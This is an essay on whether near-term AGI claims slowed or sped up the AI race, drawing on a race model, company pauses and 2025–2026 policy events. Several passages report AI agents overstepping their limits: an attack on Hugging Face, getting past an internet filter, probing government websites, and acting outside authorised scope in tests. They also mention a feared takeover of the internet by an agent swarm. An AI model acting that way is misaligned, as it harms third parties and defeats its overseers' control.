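The separation between present and future harms has its clearest practical effect in company safety policies. Most capability triggers in these policies concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Silva and Oduro, and few companies have one for discrimination. Nvidia's policy is an exception, since "unlawful discrimination at scale" leads to an ethics committee review. Most of the others would not require a company to do anything if its model turned down qualified Black applicants at a thousand employers.

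Legislators have done somewhat better. The EU's AI Act has banned some present-day practices, such as social scoring, since February 2025. Since August 2025 it has also required developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act's code of practice lists loss of control among those risks, which partly addresses the complaint in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, written a few months earlier.

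American states have mostly addressed severe risks and present harms in separate measures. California and New York adopted laws on severe risks from frontier models in 2025. Silva and Oduro count these laws as part of the shift away from present harms. But Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Weigh Government’s Role in Lowering AI Risk to Workers* (2026) reports that California, like Colorado and Illinois, also has measures against bias in automated decisions. Congress had passed no broad AI law of either kind by February 2026, when that article appeared.

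*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against drawing a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms. A single incident-reporting rule could cover both, requiring a developer to use the same form and meet the same deadline whether an agent breaks into another company's servers or a hiring model rejects people because of their race. The regulator would still need some staff who understand computer security and others who understand employment law.

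## Have claims of near-term AGI led to caution or to a faster race?

People who think AGI is near have a good reason to slow down if they also think it is dangerous, and a good reason to get there first if they think it will give its owner decisive power. Many people who work on AI believe both, so the same forecast can lead a company to hold back one model and rush to release the next.

### How a race wears away safety

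Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team gets 1 for winning safely, nothing if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, as good as its own.

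Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams and *s* is the leader's safety. If it overtakes by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, it gets about *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore the better choice whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader can't be any safer than that without being overtaken. With full enmity, the leader has a 30% chance of avoiding disaster if its lead is 0.3, and no chance if it has no lead. The threat of being overtaken reduces the leader's safety even if the runner-up never wins.

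The table gives the average chance of disaster for teams with full enmity whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and stronger teams cut safety precautions to stay ahead of it. In this simple case, the whole increase comes from teams learning their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues conclude more generally that the danger grows as teams learn more about themselves and each other.

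Reducing enmity (*e*) greatly lowers the risk. For two teams with no information, halving *e* lowers it from 50% to zero. OpenAI's Charter promises to help a safety-conscious rival, which amounts to setting *e* to zero for that rival.

The model assumes that the first powerful AI will be transformative, but not that it will arrive by any particular date. A forecast of AGI by 2030 therefore encourages racing only among people who also think that coming second would be a disaster. The model also assumes that safety never brings any advantage and that nobody can enforce an agreement, both of which are open to dispute.

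### Racing in the name of safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and that the superintelligence soon after it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He concluded that the United States should tighten security at its AI laboratories and stay ahead of China. He also argued, consistent with the model's formula, that a comfortable lead would leave time for safety work that a neck-and-neck race would not. However, a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it for safety work, and Chinese officials could respond to the essay by speeding up their own AI development.

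In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes developers more willing to cut corners and governments less willing to talk to each other. Such talk can also start a real race. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, although the United States had more missiles.

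A forum post, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, makes a similar complaint about Dario Amodei. He warns that AI could support a global totalitarian dictatorship, and he is helping the United States partly because he fears that China will get ahead. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic gives a related reason for existing: if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier. But any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use this argument, and most probably do.

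The case for racing also assumes that a country that slows down will lose its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to doubt this. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies released their models later, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Restricting American companies' computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are untested, but they weaken the claim that the United States can slow down only if China signs a treaty first.

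### What people did, and the reasons they gave

| Date | What happened | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Scientists and others call for a ban on superintelligence | Nearness |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Competition |
| By July 2026 | US restrictions hold up models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Law, based on what the models could already do |
| July 2026 | AI company employees ask for tools to slow development | Nearness of automated AI research |
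| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | Incidents |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for slower progress | Nearness and incidents |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses more training and shelves a model | Incidents and safety tests |
| September 25 | The United States and China agree to talk about AI | Unclear |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Unclear |
| November 30 | Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model | A higher safety standard for the next generation, and no incident |

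The October 2025 statement relied on two parts of the claim, that leading companies were aiming for superintelligence and that they hoped to build it within a decade. It asked for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, no leader of an AI company had signed it by the end of that month. The heads of all the major companies had signed a 2023 statement that AI might cause human extinction, but that statement asked for no restrictions. Elon Musk was the only head of a major company to sign the 2023 letter that asked for a pause.

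### Anthropic drops a pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the race model predicts, since a company without a lead risks falling behind if it is very cautious.

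Anthropic acted more cautiously than its policy required. It stopped promising to pause in February, but according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, Amodei later wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from that month until June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. This was one of Anthropic's longest voluntary delays.

In June, Amodei predicted in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "powerful AI" was likely if existing trends continued for only a year or two, and complained that legislation moves far more slowly. That month, Anthropic also offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this a pledge the company would never have to keep, because a rival would always refuse. A summary from Fudan University gives the reasoning for such a conditional pause, which is that a laboratory that stops alone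 falls behind without making the world much safer.

The government restricted AI models without waiting for rivals to agree or relying on anyone's forecast of AGI. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities.

### The employees' letter

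On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means to deliberately slow AI development.

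According to Notebookcheck, the open letter's stated reason was that companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, after which progress would no longer depend on how fast people work. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. That probably made it easier for executives to sign. Still, unlike the 2023 statement the executives had signed, it asked for something specific that could later restrain their own companies.

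The signatories blamed competition for the lack of restraint so far. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing agreement among developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk going first.

### Pauses at OpenAI

By then OpenAI had found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack. In September Pachocki gave a broader reason for caution, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

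Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared August's lull to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. An AI company that overtook its rivals during the lull would have gained customers instead of receiving a penalty, as a driver would.

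In late September OpenAI paused training and testing with tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this to an agent that had got past an internet filter during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. Days later Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI stayed in the race and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, though its caution had led it to drop one model and probably delayed it by several weeks.

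### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and Hugging Face had been attacked. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous AI, but that the same delay would now be far more useful. He believed an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

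If AGI is near, the danger is more urgent and extra time is more valuable, and both are reasons to slow down. This also implies that the best time to slow down is shortly before the most dangerous systems exist, when competition is probably at its worst.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks.
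- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow its pace and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk backed it but later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse, but a model kept inside a company can still speed up research there.

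Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with the call, The Indian Express reports. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Trump saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and China's *Global Times* calling the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei had given China some grounds for suspicion. He wanted to keep restricting its access to advanced chips so that a slowdown wouldn't let it overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

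Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. The leader has the most to gain if everyone slows down together, because it keeps its place. That is a good reason to have somebody else set the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits are unnecessary.

### What governments agreed to

On September 25 the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. An incident channel is useful whatever either side thinks about AGI, which may be why the two countries agreed on it.

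Four days later, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and its reported terms cover internal controls and outside auditors rather than the speed of development, so Trump could sign it without changing his view that America had to win the race.

### October to December

Anthropic said in its October 26 share filing that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented this delay as a step towards the laws he wanted. According to the details quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), pretraining would start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November, so that Anthropic could better protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no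 incident had caused the delay.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety-related work, and that more than 100 other employees were moving. Smaller-scale research continued. These moves may matter more than the six weeks, because the employees could stay in their new jobs long after January.

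Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. It accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a share filing carries legal risk. But the restraint applied to a future model, and Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models in November.

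Embedded evaluators could eventually check such claims. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says he thinks companies have so far let evaluators in without giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

Amodei also argued that, contrary to the race model, safety can give a company an advantage. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, while being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is a bad trade if Anthropic's own safety is still inadequate, as he believes it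 is.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a delay in training its latest model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

In late November, Pachocki proposed a way to coordinate a slowdown, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models in pretraining had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. If companies agreed on a rate of improvement, they could use these figures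 to see who exceeded it. The measure would miss gains from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, and companies would have to test their models on the same text.

Publishing figures on companies' progress could also make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, seeing rivals' progress doesn't make anyone safer when enmity between teams is complete, and they think more knowledge tends to add to the danger. But the teams in the model can't make binding agreements. If companies agree on a limit, they need shared figures to enforce it. Publishing the figures before there is an agreement could instead intensify the race by showing a company that it is only slightly behind.

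### What the claim caused and what the incidents caused

Belief that AGI was near had led to calls for restraint before the attack on Hugging Face. The statement against superintelligence came nine months before the attack, and Amodei's June essay came a month before it. Neither led the companies to pause training. Anthropic loosened its pledge in February, the only change to a company's pledge in this period, and the companies' clearest delays followed government restrictions.

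Incidents or failed tests prompted OpenAI's pauses, which came after July. The timing is only weak evidence that forecasts lead to letters and accidents lead to pauses, because capabilities were also rising quickly that summer. The employees' letter gives automated research as its reason, but it came out about a week after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, so it is impossible to tell how many people signed because of the attack.

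The two causes also depend on each other. Amodei concedes that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but it alarmed him because he thought a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly could see the same event as an embarrassing security failure at one company. If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic's delay in November is the clearest case of restraint without an incident, though the company's own incidents in the spring may have influenced the decision.

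The evidence that claims of near-term AGI sped up the race has a similar weakness. Aschenbrenner, Trump and Anthropic have all cited the importance of powerful AI as a reason to stay ahead. But companies would compete hard for customers who wanted better coding agents even if nobody had mentioned AGI. Belief in AGI probably does more to explain why investors fund a model years before it earns a profit than why a company releases one in a particular month.

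METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This is a poor test of whether the call for restraint in Amodei's essay failed, because most of the measured progress came before September 12. The finding does show that Anthropic's earlier caution, including its long delay in releasing Mythos, didn't prevent the acceleration.

The new restraint is also small compared with that speed. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, stopping all work for six weeks would reduce a year's progress from 104 weeks' worth at the old pace to 92. The actual delay stops much less than all work.

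Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones is limited in the same way. It exempts alignment, security and safety work, and the company decides which work qualifies. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A wait that long could make a real difference. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training only about one or two months apart, so a company would often have a newer model before it could use the previous one to improve later models. Congress hadn't passed such a law by early December.
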